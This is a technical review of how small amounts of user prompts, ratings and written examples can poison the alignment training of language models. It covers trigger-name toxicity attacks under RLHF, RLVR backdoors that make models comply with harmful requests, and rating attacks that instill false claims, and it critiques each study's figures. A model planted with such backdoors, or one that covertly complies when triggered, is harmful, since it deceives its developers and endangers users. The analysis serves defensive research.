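# Poisoning of language model alignment training through small amounts of user data

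## How user data enters alignment training and what poisoning it means

Developers train language models partly on what users type and how users rate the answers, so a model's users, some of whom may be hostile, help shape its later versions.

Data poisoning means deliberately placing examples in training data to change how the trained model behaves. In this report, the target is alignment training, the stage after pretraining that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. An attacker may need only a user account, not access to the developer's computers. How much the attacker can achieve depends on where user data enters the process and what other data is used with it.

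### One prompt through the training stages

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text, but this does not yet make it an assistant. According to Fortune (2022), if a user asked GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model might well write more phrases of the same sort instead of an explanation. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, used the same prompt in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). This section follows that request through alignment training.

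The first stage is supervised fine-tuning, which is training on written examples of prompts with good answers. A person writes a short, simple account of the moon landing, and training makes that answer more probable:

minimise −log π(y | x)

Here x is the prompt, y is the written answer, and π(y | x) is the probability the model gives to y after x. This objective and the ones below are averaged over all examples. The model learns by imitation, so whoever writes y directly controls what the model imitates.

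Next comes the reward model, a model trained to score answers as people would. The fine-tuned model writes two accounts of the moon landing and a person marks the better one. The result is a preference pair: two answers to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. Training fits the scores to the labels:

minimise −log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻))

R is the reward model's score, y⁺ is the preferred answer and y⁻ is the other one. The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, which here represents the probability that a person would prefer y⁺. If y⁺ scores 2 points higher than y⁻, that probability is 88 percent. If a rater swaps the two labels, training with the same formula pushes the scores in the opposite direction.

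In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model then receives the moon-landing prompt again and writes a fresh answer. The reward model scores it, and training adjusts the language model to do well on the score minus a penalty for drifting from its starting point:

maximise R(x, y) − β · d(x, y), where d(x, y) = log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

π₀ is a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning, and d measures how much more probable the answer has become since then. Averaged over the model's own answers, d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the distance between two probability distributions. The number β sets the price of drifting. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, explain that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and stops it from collapsing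 onto a few high-scoring answers. It restrains honest and hostile influences alike, since nothing in the formula depends on where a prompt came from.

The same paper introduced DPO, which trains directly on preference pairs and needs no separate reward model. The model that best satisfies the RLHF objective has a known form: it gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(R(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives R(x, y) = β · d(x, y) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. In a comparison between two answers to one prompt that term cancels, so β · d can take the place of the reward:

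minimise −log σ(β · d(x, y⁺) − β · d(x, y⁻))

With DPO, the label on the moon-landing pair acts directly on the language model, without a reward model in between. DPO also gives the most weight to pairs that the model currently ranks opposite to their labels, and these include mislabelled pairs.

KTO goes further and drops the pairs. It learns from single answers marked good or bad, such as one account of the moon landing with a thumbs up. With equal weight on good and bad answers, the objective is:

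minimise 1 − σ(f · β · (d(x, y) − z))

The mark f is +1 for a good answer and −1 for a bad one, and z is a baseline, the model's average drift from π₀. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, found that the method matched or beat DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters. They stress that such marks are cheaper and more abundant than preference pairs. *MR-Align* (2025) builds on the method to make reasoning models more factual. KTO matters for poisoning because anyone who presses a thumbs-up button supplies the data it needs.

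Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that an example's effect on KTO training approaches zero as the model's rating of the answer becomes extremely high or extremely low. KTO may therefore ignore some mislabelled answers, but it may also ignore difficult answers that it should learn from. They also showed that when raters disagree, DPO can in the worst case end up favouring the minority's answer, but only if the majority is thin and the starting model already strongly favours that answer. Both results concern ordinary noise, and neither guarantees protection against poisoning, because a hostile rater can choose which labels to corrupt.

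### Customer prompts in InstructGPT

InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, is the best-documented early case of user data in this process. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used prompts from customers who had tried earlier versions in the Playground, OpenAI's web page for experimenting with its models. OpenAI repeatedly notified these customers that it could train on their data. The researchers did not use data from customers who had built the model into their own products.

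About 40 contractors, whom the paper calls labelers, supplied the human judgement. The customers' share of the training prompts rose from stage to stage:

| Stage | Prompts from labelers | Prompts from customers | Customers' share | Source of answers and judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 11% | Labelers wrote the answers |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 80% | Models wrote, labelers ranked |
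| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 100% | Model wrote, reward model scored |

A customer who typed the moon-landing prompt therefore did not decide the answer. In the first two stages, a prompt affected the model only through the work of a hired person. In the last stage, every prompt came from a customer, and only the reward model scored the language model's answers. No person would have checked a prompt at that stage, even if it reliably produced a bad answer with a good score.

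Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI screened the prompts by removing near-duplicates, which they found by looking for long shared openings, and by accepting at most 200 prompts per user ID. Human annotators also removed personal information from the prompts before training, according to OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), but they did this to protect privacy, not to look for sabotage.

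The labels were noisy even without an attacker. Labelers agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, so an unusual ranking alone would not have identified a dishonest rater. All of this describes a system from 2022 and may not reflect what companies do with user data now.

### Three aims of poisoning

The US standards institute NIST (2025) defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning system. It classifies these attacks by purpose, and three purposes matter for language models.

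The crudest form of poisoning is general degradation, which makes the model perform badly on every task, including explaining the moon landing. NIST notes that standard performance measures usually detect this because the damage is large and widespread.

A narrower attack aims to bias the model on one subject. The poisoned model might call the moon landing a hoax and still answer questions about cooking, tax and Shakespeare well. Overall scores barely change, so a developer finds the bias only by asking about that subject.

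The third aim is a backdoor, behaviour that a poisoned model shows only when a particular cue, called the trigger, is present. The trigger may be a word, a phrase or a situation. Here the model gives the six-year-old a good explanation unless the trigger appears in the prompt. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) points out that typical evaluations can miss backdoors for this reason. A poisoned change that ordinary tests do not reveal is a covert compromise.

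In practice the second and third aims overlap. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (Wan, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) studied attacks in which the name of a public figure acts as the trigger. One could equally call the outcome a bias about that person. The cases differ in who sets off the behaviour. Ordinary users type famous names every day, so the harm reaches many people and someone may notice it. A trigger that only the attacker knows harms nobody until the attacker uses it, and a tester is unlikely to find it by chance. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that an attacker can also use a concept as the trigger, rather than a fixed string, because language models can parse complex meaning.

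### The injection rate

Experiments usually state the amount of poison as an injection rate:

r = p / (p + c)

where p is the number of poisoned examples and c the number of clean ones in the training set concerned. A rate of 1 percent sounds the same everywhere, but it stands for very different amounts of work. The table shows how many people that work would take if each contributed 6 prompts, the average per customer in InstructGPT's reinforcement learning set, or 200, the most that OpenAI accepted from one user ID.

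| Training set | Poisoned at 1% | Clean | Contributors at 6 prompts each | Accounts at 200 prompts each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 40 | 3,960 | 7 | 1 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 19,800 | about 33 | 1 |
| 31,144 (InstructGPT) | 311 | 30,833 | about 52 | 2 |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 990,000 | about 1,670 | 50 |

The first two sizes come from *The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024), which estimates that 2 to 10 attackers could reach 1 percent. It assumes 37.56 prompts per user and attributes that figure to InstructGPT, but the InstructGPT paper reports no such average. The figure equals the sum of the paper's training average (6.01) and validation average (31.55), which come from different sets of customers. At the training average, an attack would need more people than estimated. But a determined attacker could submit more prompts than the average user, and under the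 cap of 200 prompts per user, very few accounts would have been enough. All the figures in the table hold only if every hostile prompt enters the training set.

Poisoning rates can mislead readers who overlook how they are calculated or what unit they count. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) defines its poisoning ratio as poisoned examples divided by ordinary ones, p/c. At 1 percent, this is nearly the same as the injection rate, the poisoned share of all examples, but a ratio of 10 percent is an injection rate of 9.1 percent. The unit matters more, because one prompt can produce many preference pairs. InstructGPT's labelers ranked between 4 and 9 answers to each prompt, which produced between 6 and 36 pairs, so the share of prompts that are poisoned can differ from the share of pairs. Separate experiments address whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned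 examples or their absolute number.

### Who controls what

An attacker with the least control can choose only prompts. InstructGPT customers are in this position, and Chen and colleagues assume the same of their attacker, who can use the model like anyone else but knows nothing about the reward model or the base model. The model writes every answer and the reward model scores it. To do damage, the attacker has to find prompts for which the developer's own system produces and rewards the wrong behaviour.

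An attacker who can also rate answers influences which answers count as good. Hillel and colleagues study this case, in which the user chooses the prompt and gives a thumbs up or thumbs down, but the model always writes the answer. They list three reasons developers have seen little risk in such feedback. Many honest ratings should dilute a few bad ones, preference training supposedly changes tone and style more than knowledge, and users cannot dictate what an answer says. This last constraint limits the attacker most, because a user can reward a false account of the moon landing only after getting the model to write one.

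The most powerful attacker supplies answers and labels too. Wan and colleagues assume that someone can slip whole examples, with both input and output, into the data for supervised fine-tuning. In their stricter case, the outputs must be correct, so that the examples would pass a human check. In the looser case, the attacker may write anything, which is realistic if the developer doesn't inspect user data. NIST reports that backdoor attacks with correct labels typically need more poisoned examples.

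Hired annotators fall between these positions. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, assume a hostile annotator who writes prompts and marks which of two answers is better, but cannot write the answers. A user with a thumbs-up button is in a similar position, except that the annotator's labels are collected to train the reward model, while the user's ratings may not be used for training.

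The experiments in the following sections are grouped by this control: prompts alone, then ratings, then written answers and preference labels. A result obtained with more control does not show what users with less control can do. Even if 100 hand-written false answers can corrupt a model, 100 prompts may not, because the person who sends the prompts still depends on the model to write the false answers and on the reward model to score them highly. Rando and Tramèr expected RLHF to be harder to poison than supervised fine-tuning for this reason, since their attacker can neither choose the model's answers nor mislabel them during the reinforcement learning phase. It is safer to infer that a result obtained with less control also holds for users with more, since anyone who can write whole examples can also write prompts.

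## Experiments that poison only the prompts

In September 2024, Chen and colleagues published an experiment on the weakest kind of attacker, one who can only write prompts. After alignment training in which 1 percent of the prompts were hostile, a model wrote far more toxic text when a particular name appeared. This is evidence that prompts alone can do damage, but the 1 percent figure comes from only two poisoned models, and the paper's other results only partly support it.

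### How a prompt alone can do harm

The attack depends on mistakes by the reward model. Usually it gives toxic answers low scores, and training makes such answers rarer. For some prompts, though, the language model tends to write toxic answers that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and training makes those answers more common. If these prompts all mention one name, the language model can learn to associate that name with toxic answers.

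The formula for the ideal result of RLHF, given earlier, shows how large the effect can be. If the toxic answer to a prompt scores Δ points more than the polite one, full training changes the odds of toxicity as follows, with β again the price of drifting:

new odds = old odds × exp(Δ/β)

In an invented example, a model answers a prompt toxically one time in five, which is odds of 0.25, and β is 0.2. If the reward model wrongly scores the toxic answer 0.3 points higher than a non-toxic one, the odds rise to 1.12 and the model answers toxically 53 percent of the time. If the reward model correctly scores it 0.3 points lower, the rate falls to 5 percent. But if the model starts out giving the toxic answer once in a million tries, the same scoring error raises the rate only to about 4.5 in a million. The example shows that the attack needs both a language model that is fairly likely to write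 toxic text and a reward model that fails to detect it.

Chen and colleagues compared two kinds of hostile prompt. Selected prompts are existing sentences, while generated prompts are produced by a computer search. Before poisoning anything, the researchers tried both kinds on several models. The answers to generated prompts were highly toxic and scored highly, while the answers to selected prompts scored similarly but were less toxic. The researchers also found that mentioning the name tended to lower the score, so they expected random prompts containing it to be harmless.

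### The design

The largest model in the experiment was Meta's Llama-2-7B-chat, with 7 billion parameters. The others were GPT-Neo models with 125 million, 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion parameters, which the research group EleutherAI built as open replicas of GPT-3. The paper calls them GPT-3, but they are much smaller than OpenAI's model of that name.

The researchers trained these models on about 4,000 prompts from two public datasets, RealToxicityPrompts and DailyDialog. RealToxicityPrompts contains sentences from the internet that can lead a model to write toxic text, and the researchers kept only the least toxic tenth. DailyDialog contains everyday conversations. They used proximal policy optimization (PPO), the reinforcement learning algorithm also used to train InstructGPT. They prepared the hostile prompts using substitutes for the target model and its reward model. In the main experiments,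 the trigger was the name of a political figure.

In most runs the reward model was a hate-speech classifier. Others used a toxic-comment classifier or a sentiment classifier. Unlike InstructGPT's reward model, none of these was trained on human rankings of answers. They score only whether a text looks hateful, toxic or negative. A reward model that also scores whether an answer is helpful and fits the question may fail in different ways, so these tests cannot support the claim in Chen and colleagues' abstract that compromise is "potentially inevitable" whatever the reward model.

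To measure the attack's effect, the researchers gave each model 700 toxic comments from Wikipedia, with and without the trigger, and used a separate classifier to score the toxicity of the replies. Because every test comment was toxic, the scores measure how a model responds to provocation, which may differ from how it answers an ordinary question about the politician. The scores are also averages rather than attack success rates, so a score of 0.25 could mean that a quarter of the replies were extremely toxic or that all of them were mildly toxic.

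### Llama-2 and the 1 percent figure

The table gives the average toxicity of Llama-2's replies at each injection rate. The number of poisoned prompts is based on a training set of 4,000. Before any of this training, the model scored 0.079 without the trigger and 0.074 with it.

| Injection rate | Poisoned prompts | Selected: without trigger | Selected: with trigger | Change | Generated: without trigger | Generated: with trigger | Change |
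|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 | 0.109 | 0.138 | +26.5% | 0.078 | 0.254 | +226.9% |
| 5% | 200 | 0.156 | 0.169 | +7.6% | 0.131 | 0.179 | +36.2% |
| 10% | 400 | 0.120 | 0.168 | +39.6% | 0.134 | 0.184 | +37.1% |
| 20% | 800 | 0.079 | 0.203 | +157.4% | 0.129 | 0.232 | +79.4% |
| 50% | 2,000 | 0.136 | 0.204 | +50.4% | 0.139 | 0.217 | +56.4% |

The abstract describes the 1 percent result as toxicity "up to two times higher" with the trigger. For generated prompts, the score with the trigger was 3.3 times the score without it, which is close to the abstract's figure only if "two times higher" means an increase of 200 percent. The text also gives the range for selected prompts as 26.5 to 157.4 percent, which leaves out the 7.6 percent at an injection rate of 5 percent.

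Surprisingly, more poison did not do more harm. With 40 generated prompts, the trigger raised toxicity by 0.176, but with 2,000 it raised it by only 0.078. The percentage increases fell partly because the poisoned models became more toxic even without the trigger, so the same triggered score counts as a smaller increase. That does not explain why the triggered score itself was highest at the lowest poisoning rate. Large amounts of this poison may interfere with learning the association, or the 1 percent model may just have been an unusual run. Chen and colleagues mention no repeated runs and give no error bars, so it is unclear which explanation is right.

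It is possible to put a limit on one source of error, the variation among the 700 replies. A score between 0 and 1 with average m has a variance of at most m(1 − m), so the standard error of the average is at most:

√( m(1 − m) / 700 )

If the replies with and without the trigger are treated as separate samples, the standard error of the difference at 1 percent is at most about 0.02 for either kind of prompt. The rise of 0.176 from generated prompts is far too large to be sampling error, but the rise of 0.029 from selected prompts may well be. Neither comparison accounts for differences between training runs, which could be larger.

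The Llama-2 results also lack a comparison with a model trained on clean data. The only comparison is with the original Llama-2, which had no additional training. Training on clean data can itself change how a model reacts to a name, as it did with the smallest GPT-Neo model. Before training, that model's toxicity was 0.223 without the name and 0.144 with it. After training on clean everyday dialogue, it was 0.125 without the name and 0.222 with it, an increase of 78 percent by the measure in the table above.

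The attack was also not well hidden on Llama-2. The attacker wanted a model that became safer on everything except the trigger, but eight of the ten poisoned models were more toxic without the trigger than the original, most of them by more than half. The exceptions were the model with 20 percent selected prompts and the one with 1 percent generated prompts, which is also the model behind the headline figure. A developer could have noticed the increase in toxicity by comparing the new version with the old one on a standard toxicity test.

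### Controls on the smaller models

The GPT-Neo experiments do include clean models. They also include a second control, in which the researchers added randomly chosen prompts containing the trigger. If carefully crafted prompts matter, they should do more harm than random ones. These are the toxicity scores with the trigger present:

| Model and training prompts | Clean model | Random prompts | Selected prompts | Generated prompts |
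|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.7B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.189 | 0.346 |
| 1.3B, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.265 | 0.238 | 0.290 | 0.321 |
| 125M, RealToxicityPrompts | 0.225 | 0.302 | 0.340 | 0.298 |
| 2.7B, DailyDialog | 0.056 | 0.130 | 0.201 | 0.252 |
| 1.3B, DailyDialog | 0.164 | 0.256 | 0.235 | 0.199 |
| 125M, DailyDialog | 0.222 | 0.169 | 0.173 | 0.243 |

Generated prompts scored higher than clean training in all six cases, which is the paper's best evidence that the attack works. The effect was large on the 2.7B model and mostly small on the others. Selected prompts scored higher than clean training in four of the six cases.

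On the 1.3B model trained on everyday dialogue, random prompts did more harm than either kind of crafted prompt. On the 125M model, random prompts did as much harm as generated prompts in one case and about as much as selected prompts in the other. Just adding prompts that mention the name may therefore be enough to change how some small models treat it, or the differences may be noise.

The paper lists the untrained 125M model twice, once beside each training set, with triggered scores of 0.197 and 0.144. These should be two measurements of the same model, so the difference of 0.053 suggests how noisy the scores are. That difference is larger than the effect of generated prompts in two of the six cases.

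Some of the small models also became more toxic without the trigger. The 125M model trained on RealToxicityPrompts had a toxicity score of 0.225 when clean, 0.329 when poisoned with selected prompts and 0.269 when poisoned with generated ones. For the larger models, poisoning mostly left the score without the trigger at or below that of the clean model, as the attacker intended.

Chen and colleagues do not state the injection rate for the GPT-Neo comparison, so none of these results can be assigned to a rate of 1 percent. The rates they do state for GPT-Neo are between 3 and 10 percent. Only the first row of the Llama-2 table tests 1 percent.

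### Other triggers, reward models and training conditions

The crafted prompts worked better with other triggers. The researchers tried two country names and a phone brand, and for all three, both kinds of crafted prompt left the model more toxic when the trigger was present than random prompts did. With generated prompts, the trigger raised the model's toxicity by 24 to 89 percent compared with the same model without it. With selected prompts, the increase was 17 to 36 percent. With random prompts, the change ranged from a fall of 15 percent to a rise of less than 1 percent. The comparison did not include a clean model.

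The attack also had an effect in a test where the political name could appear anywhere in the sentence. The 2.7B model scored 0.29 after training with generated prompts and 0.21 with selected ones, compared with 0.18 with random prompts and 0.13 after clean training.

Changing the reward model weakened the effect. With the toxic-comment classifier, generated prompts brought the 125M model's triggered toxicity to 0.191, compared with 0.130 for random prompts. With the sentiment classifier, the corresponding scores were 0.175 and 0.151, and selected prompts slightly reduced toxicity. The 0.024 difference comes from a single small model, so it is weak support for a general claim about reward models.

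Longer training seemed to make models more vulnerable. Chen and colleagues varied how many times PPO reused each batch of answers, from 20 to 40. Across these settings, the trigger changed a clean model's toxicity by −0.030 to −0.003. It raised toxicity by 0.045 to 0.117 in models poisoned with selected prompts and by 0.014 to 0.055 in those poisoned with generated ones. The researchers describe a trade-off in which reusing each batch more improves alignment but also strengthens the poisoning. This comparison is better evidence than the Llama-2 table because the trigger name barely changes the clean model's toxicity, but the paper gives no injection rate for it.

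Selected prompts also opened a wider gap than generated prompts on the 2.7B model at rates of 3, 6 and 10 percent, averaging 11.7 points against 5.5. On Llama-2 at 1 percent, generated prompts opened the wider gap. It is hard to predict the effect on another model when its size and the ranking of the two kinds of prompts change this much between experiments.

The size of the training set had no consistent influence either. With 10 percent poison, selected prompts had practically no effect on the 125M model when the set held 4,000 prompts, but they produced a gap of 4.4 points at 12,000. Generated prompts also had their largest reported effect at 12,000, again 4.4 points, compared with 2.6 points at 20,000. In these experiments, 400 poisoned prompts had less effect on a small model than 40 apparently had on Llama-2.

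To check that the poisoned models still worked normally, the researchers measured perplexity, a rough measure of fluency that is low when a language model predicts a text well. The poisoned models' replies were about as fluent as those of clean models. The exact figures are unreliable, because the paper reports the same pair of values for the clean model in one paragraph and for a poisoned model in the next. The paper also did not test whether the poisoned models had become worse at following instructions or getting facts right, which can happen without a loss of fluency.

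### How many users the attack would need

Chen and colleagues' estimate of 2 to 10 attackers rests on a simple division. For a training set of N prompts, an injection rate r and k prompts per attacker, the number needed is:

attackers = r · N / k

Dividing 40 to 200 hostile prompts by the paper's doubtful average of 37.56 prompts per user gives 1.07 to 5.3, or 2 to 6 attackers after rounding up. The upper figure of 10 does not follow from these assumptions. At the same average, poisoning InstructGPT's actual reinforcement learning set of 31,144 prompts would take 9 attackers.

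A larger uncertainty is how many of the hostile prompts the developer would use. A company with many users might collect a million prompts and draw 20,000 of them at random. To make up 1 percent of the sample, the attackers would have to supply about 1 percent of the collection, or 10,000 prompts. At 37.56 prompts each, that would take 267 people instead of 6. The number of attackers needed therefore depends on the size of the collection, which outsiders usually don't know.

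The estimate also assumes that 1 percent is enough for a training set of any size. The 1 percent tests used about 4,000 prompts. The only experiment with 20,000 prompts used an injection rate of 10 percent, or 2,000 hostile prompts, which would take 54 attackers at the same average number of prompts per person. The calculation therefore shows that a small group could plausibly reach 1 percent of a small training set, but not that a handful of users could corrupt a large commercial model.

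### Models that refuse

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the attack may be much harder on stronger models. Systems such as ChatGPT may refuse many of the hostile prompts, and an attacker might have to collect a very large number of candidates to find some that work, as in the once-in-a-million case calculated above. When the model refuses a prompt, the reward model has no toxic output to reward by mistake, so that prompt does little to poison the training.

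The success of the attack also depends on the reward model. The paper argues that no reward model catches every toxic answer, so some suitable prompts will always exist, and it suggests checking highly scored answers with several reward models. The argument is reasonable, but it does not show that an outsider can find enough of these prompts, or that they will still work after the language model has changed. The largest model tested had 7 billion parameters, and the paper reports no attack on a commercial system.

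### Poisoned prompts when a program checks the answer

Newer models are also trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program rather than a reward model checks each answer, for example by comparing the result of a mathematics problem with the known solution or by running code against tests. This avoids the reward model's errors in judging quality, but the program checks only whether the task has been solved, not whether the rest of the response is safe.

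*Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) studied an attacker who adds prompts to the training set, each paired with the correct solution to a checkable task. The attacker cannot alter the checking program or write the model's responses, but still has more control than the attacker in Chen and colleagues' study, because ordinary chat messages do not come with verified solutions. A developer who downloads a public set of mathematics problems may be more exposed to this attack than one who trains on conversations with users.

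The researchers added 200 poisoned items to sets of about 8,000 mathematics problems, 13,000 science questions or 10,000 programming tasks. The injection rates were therefore 2.4, 1.5 and 2.0 percent. (The abstract's "less than 2%" is wrong for mathematics.) The aim was a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate with the trigger present, as a range over the three kinds of task:

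| Model | Clean model | Poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 13.0–13.5% | 71.6–74.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.2–15.6% | 61.9–67.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 10.8–11.2% | 60.5–64.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 25.7–25.8% | 67.1–73.2% |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 10.7–11.5% | 72.9–76.3% |

The attack success rate rose from 15 to 69 percent on average. This effect is much larger and steadier than the one in the toxicity experiments, and it appears on every model against a proper clean comparison. It is unclear how the paper arrives at its average safety loss of 73 percent, since the rise is 54 percentage points.

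The way of counting makes the rates look higher than a user might expect. Guo and colleagues let the model answer each request eight times and counted a success if at least one answer was harmful. If every attempt had the same chance p of producing a harmful answer, the two would be related by:

success rate = 1 − (1 − p)⁸

A success rate of 69 percent would then correspond to a 14 percent chance per attempt, and the clean models' 15 percent to a 2 percent chance. Real requests differ in difficulty, so the true averages per attempt are higher. On the 7B Qwen model, the mean harmfulness score rose from 0.05 to 0.35, according to the paper. Because an attacker can ask again, counting the best of eight attempts is a fair measure of the danger from someone who knows the trigger, but it does not give the share of single answers that would be harmful.

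Ordinary tests would probably not have detected the change. Without the trigger, the poisoned models' safety scores stayed within 0.6 points of the clean models', and their accuracy on mathematics, science and programming stayed within 1.4 points. The attack was also more successful in this respect than the one on Llama-2, which usually left visible traces.

Reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before answering, were no safer. In a small, 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, the attack success rate rose from 22.5 percent in the original model to 84.2 percent after poisoned mathematics training and 79.6 percent after poisoned programming training. The attack succeeded slightly more often when the reasoning was longer.

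Poisoning supervised fine-tuning, where the attacker also controls the answers, took fewer examples. On the 3B Qwen model, Guo and colleagues reached a success rate of 67.4 percent with 50 examples that included written answers, compared with 68.9 percent with 200 poisoned prompts. However, the backdoor from the prompts carried over better to unfamiliar kinds of harmful request. On tests of harmful behaviour by AI agents and of risky code, it succeeded 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 38.9 percent for a backdoor from 200 examples with written answers.

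In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) do not attack GRPO, the algorithm that Guo and colleagues used, because they consider it robust to poisoned preference data. The two positions are compatible because when a program is the judge, there are no preference labels to corrupt, but an attacker can still poison the prompts.

Guo and colleagues also describe practical limits. Their trigger is a long set of instructions instead of a word or short phrase, so a filter can detect it more easily. Nobody would type it by accident, so an attacker could use the backdoor to get harmful help from the model, but not to make the model harm ordinary users when they ask questions. The method is also impractical for tasks such as classification or sentiment analysis, and the researchers have used it only to make models comply with harmful requests.

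## Experiments that poison only the ratings

The training treats a thumbs up as evidence of a good answer, so an attacker who can rate answers does not have to find prompts that fool a reward model. Hilel and colleagues at MIT and IBM published the main experiment on this kind of attacker, *LLM Hypnosis*, in July 2025 and revised it in 2026. Using only ratings, they got a model to favour invented facts and false news in multiple-choice tests. The model rarely repeated these claims in open-ended answers, but it often wrote insecure code.

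### How ratings can teach a claim

The attacker gets the model to include a false claim in some of its answers and approves only those answers. KTO makes approved answers more probable. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, the claim can also become more probable when someone else asks about the subject.

The attack therefore requires a model that will sometimes write the claim. On their conference poster, Hilel and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B, the model they poisoned, wrote it 68 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for Qwen 2.5 and 43 percent for GPT-5. A commercial model can therefore supply answers for a hostile user to approve, although the researchers could not retrain GPT-5 to see what those approvals would do. Refusals may protect strong models against the toxic prompts in Chen and colleagues' study, but they probably help less here because a false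 sentence about an imaginary animal looks harmless.

### The main test

The researchers used KTO to train Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 2,000 rated answers. The attack supplied 200 of these (10 percent). The other 1,800 came from UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that stood in for honest users' ratings. The false claims described animals that do not exist.

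Hilel and colleagues measured success by counting how often the model assigned a false statement a higher probability than an ordinary answer. They tried two variants of the attack, and in the more successful one, the rated conversations were closer to the later test questions. For comparison, they let the attacker write the poisoned answers directly.

| Training | False claim preferred | General test score |
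|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 63.2% |
| Ratings only, first variant | 51% | about 60% |
| Ratings only, second variant | 65% | about 60% |
| Attacker writes the answers | 97% | 62.9% |

(The first version of the paper also gives the starting figure as 0.05 percent, probably a proportion mislabelled as a percentage.)

A model that picked between the two options at random would score 50 percent, so the first variant removed the model's strong preference for the ordinary answer without making it clearly favour the false claim. Even 65 percent is only a moderate preference. The gap between 65 and 97 percent shows how much less effective the attack is when the attacker can't write the answers.

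Some of the success may also come from recall. The published settings list the same file of invented facts for both training and evaluation, so the test may have included statements the model had already seen.

The general test was TinyMMLU, a short multiple-choice exam covering school and university subjects. The model's scores stayed stable, which shows that the poisoning did little damage to its other knowledge. A developer who relied on such exams would therefore miss the attack.

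One account could have supplied all the poison in this test under InstructGPT's limit of 200 prompts per user ID. But poisoning 10 percent of a set of one million ratings would take 100,000 examples, or 500 accounts at the same limit.

### Adding more poison and more clean data

Hilel and colleagues next varied the numbers of both poisoned and clean examples, combining 0 to 1,000 poisoned examples with 0 to 10,000 clean ones. They used false financial headlines about Apple, the S&P 500 share index, the US Federal Reserve and US unemployment. For each combination, they trained 60 models per headline, or 240 across the four headlines, so the averages are much less likely to depend on one unusual run.

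The first version of the paper describes two rows of the results in detail:

| Clean examples | False headline preferred, no poison | With 1,000 poisoned examples | Injection rate | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 26.75% | 85% | 33.3% | 58 points |
| 10,000 | 32% | 73% | 9.1% | 41 points |

Models trained without any poison already preferred the false headline about a third of the time. Hilel and colleagues attribute this to the weakness of a 7-billion-parameter model, which often makes things up. The headlines were also plausible, which made them easier to instill through poisoning than the imaginary animals.

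Using five times as much clean data reduced the rise by 30 percent, so dilution weakened the attack by much less than it lowered the injection rate. This resembles the finding from pretraining that the number of poisoned examples can matter more than their share.

However, the clean data did unusually little to counteract the poisoned ratings. Zephyr had already been trained on UltraFeedback, and the researchers chose that dataset partly because training on it again should change the model very little. The clean examples also had nothing to do with the headlines. On a real service, honest users would ask about Apple and unemployment too, and some of them would vote down a false answer. The experiment shows that unrelated feedback does not cancel the effect of the poison, but it does not test what happens when honest users rate answers on the same subject.

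### One in ten or one in a hundred?

The revised paper attributes the 73 percent result to a 1:100 ratio of poisoned to clean examples, but the first version attributes it to 1,000 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, a ratio of 1:10. If the revised ratio is correct, the injection rate was 0.99 percent, and this result would be the strongest evidence that hostile ratings can change a model's preferences when they make up only about 1 percent of the data.

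The first version states explicitly that success rises from 32 to 73 percent as the poisoned examples increase from 0 to 1,000. But the same paper also gives a success rate of 75 to 87 percent for 250 to 1,000 poisoned examples, a range that excludes 73 percent. It also describes the attack as effective against clean sets "orders of magnitude larger", which fits 1:100 better than 1:10. The researchers did test 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, so the revision could be referring to a real result.

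The explicit numbers are the better guide, so until the researchers clarify the point, it is safer to read the 73 percent as a result at 9.1 percent poison. The main test also used 10 percent, so the study provides no reliable figure for an injection rate of 1 percent.

### What the model writes in free answers

A multiple-choice score can overstate how often users would see a false statement. Suppose a model gives a false sentence a probability of two in a million and the ordinary sentence one in a million. The false sentence counts as the model's answer because it is the more probable of the two, but when the model writes freely, it will almost always write something else.

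The revised paper tests free answers and reports much weaker results. At the study's ordinary data volumes, neither the invented facts nor the false news appeared in these answers. When the researchers poisoned 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the claims appeared in 16 percent of answers, but an attacker who supplies half of all ratings is no longer hidden among honest users. The poster by Hilel and colleagues gives lower figures, 11 percent for invented facts and 8 percent for false news, both with large training sets.

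GPT-4o judged these answers. It scored each one from 0 to 1 for explicit repetition of a false claim (E) and for subtler influence (I), which the researchers combined as follows:

score = 0.7 · E + 0.3 · I

An answer counted as poisoned if it scored at least 0.4. Subtle influence alone could contribute at most 0.3, so a suspicious tone was not enough, but a partial repetition combined with related themes could reach the threshold. The low success rates are therefore not the result of counting only exact copies.

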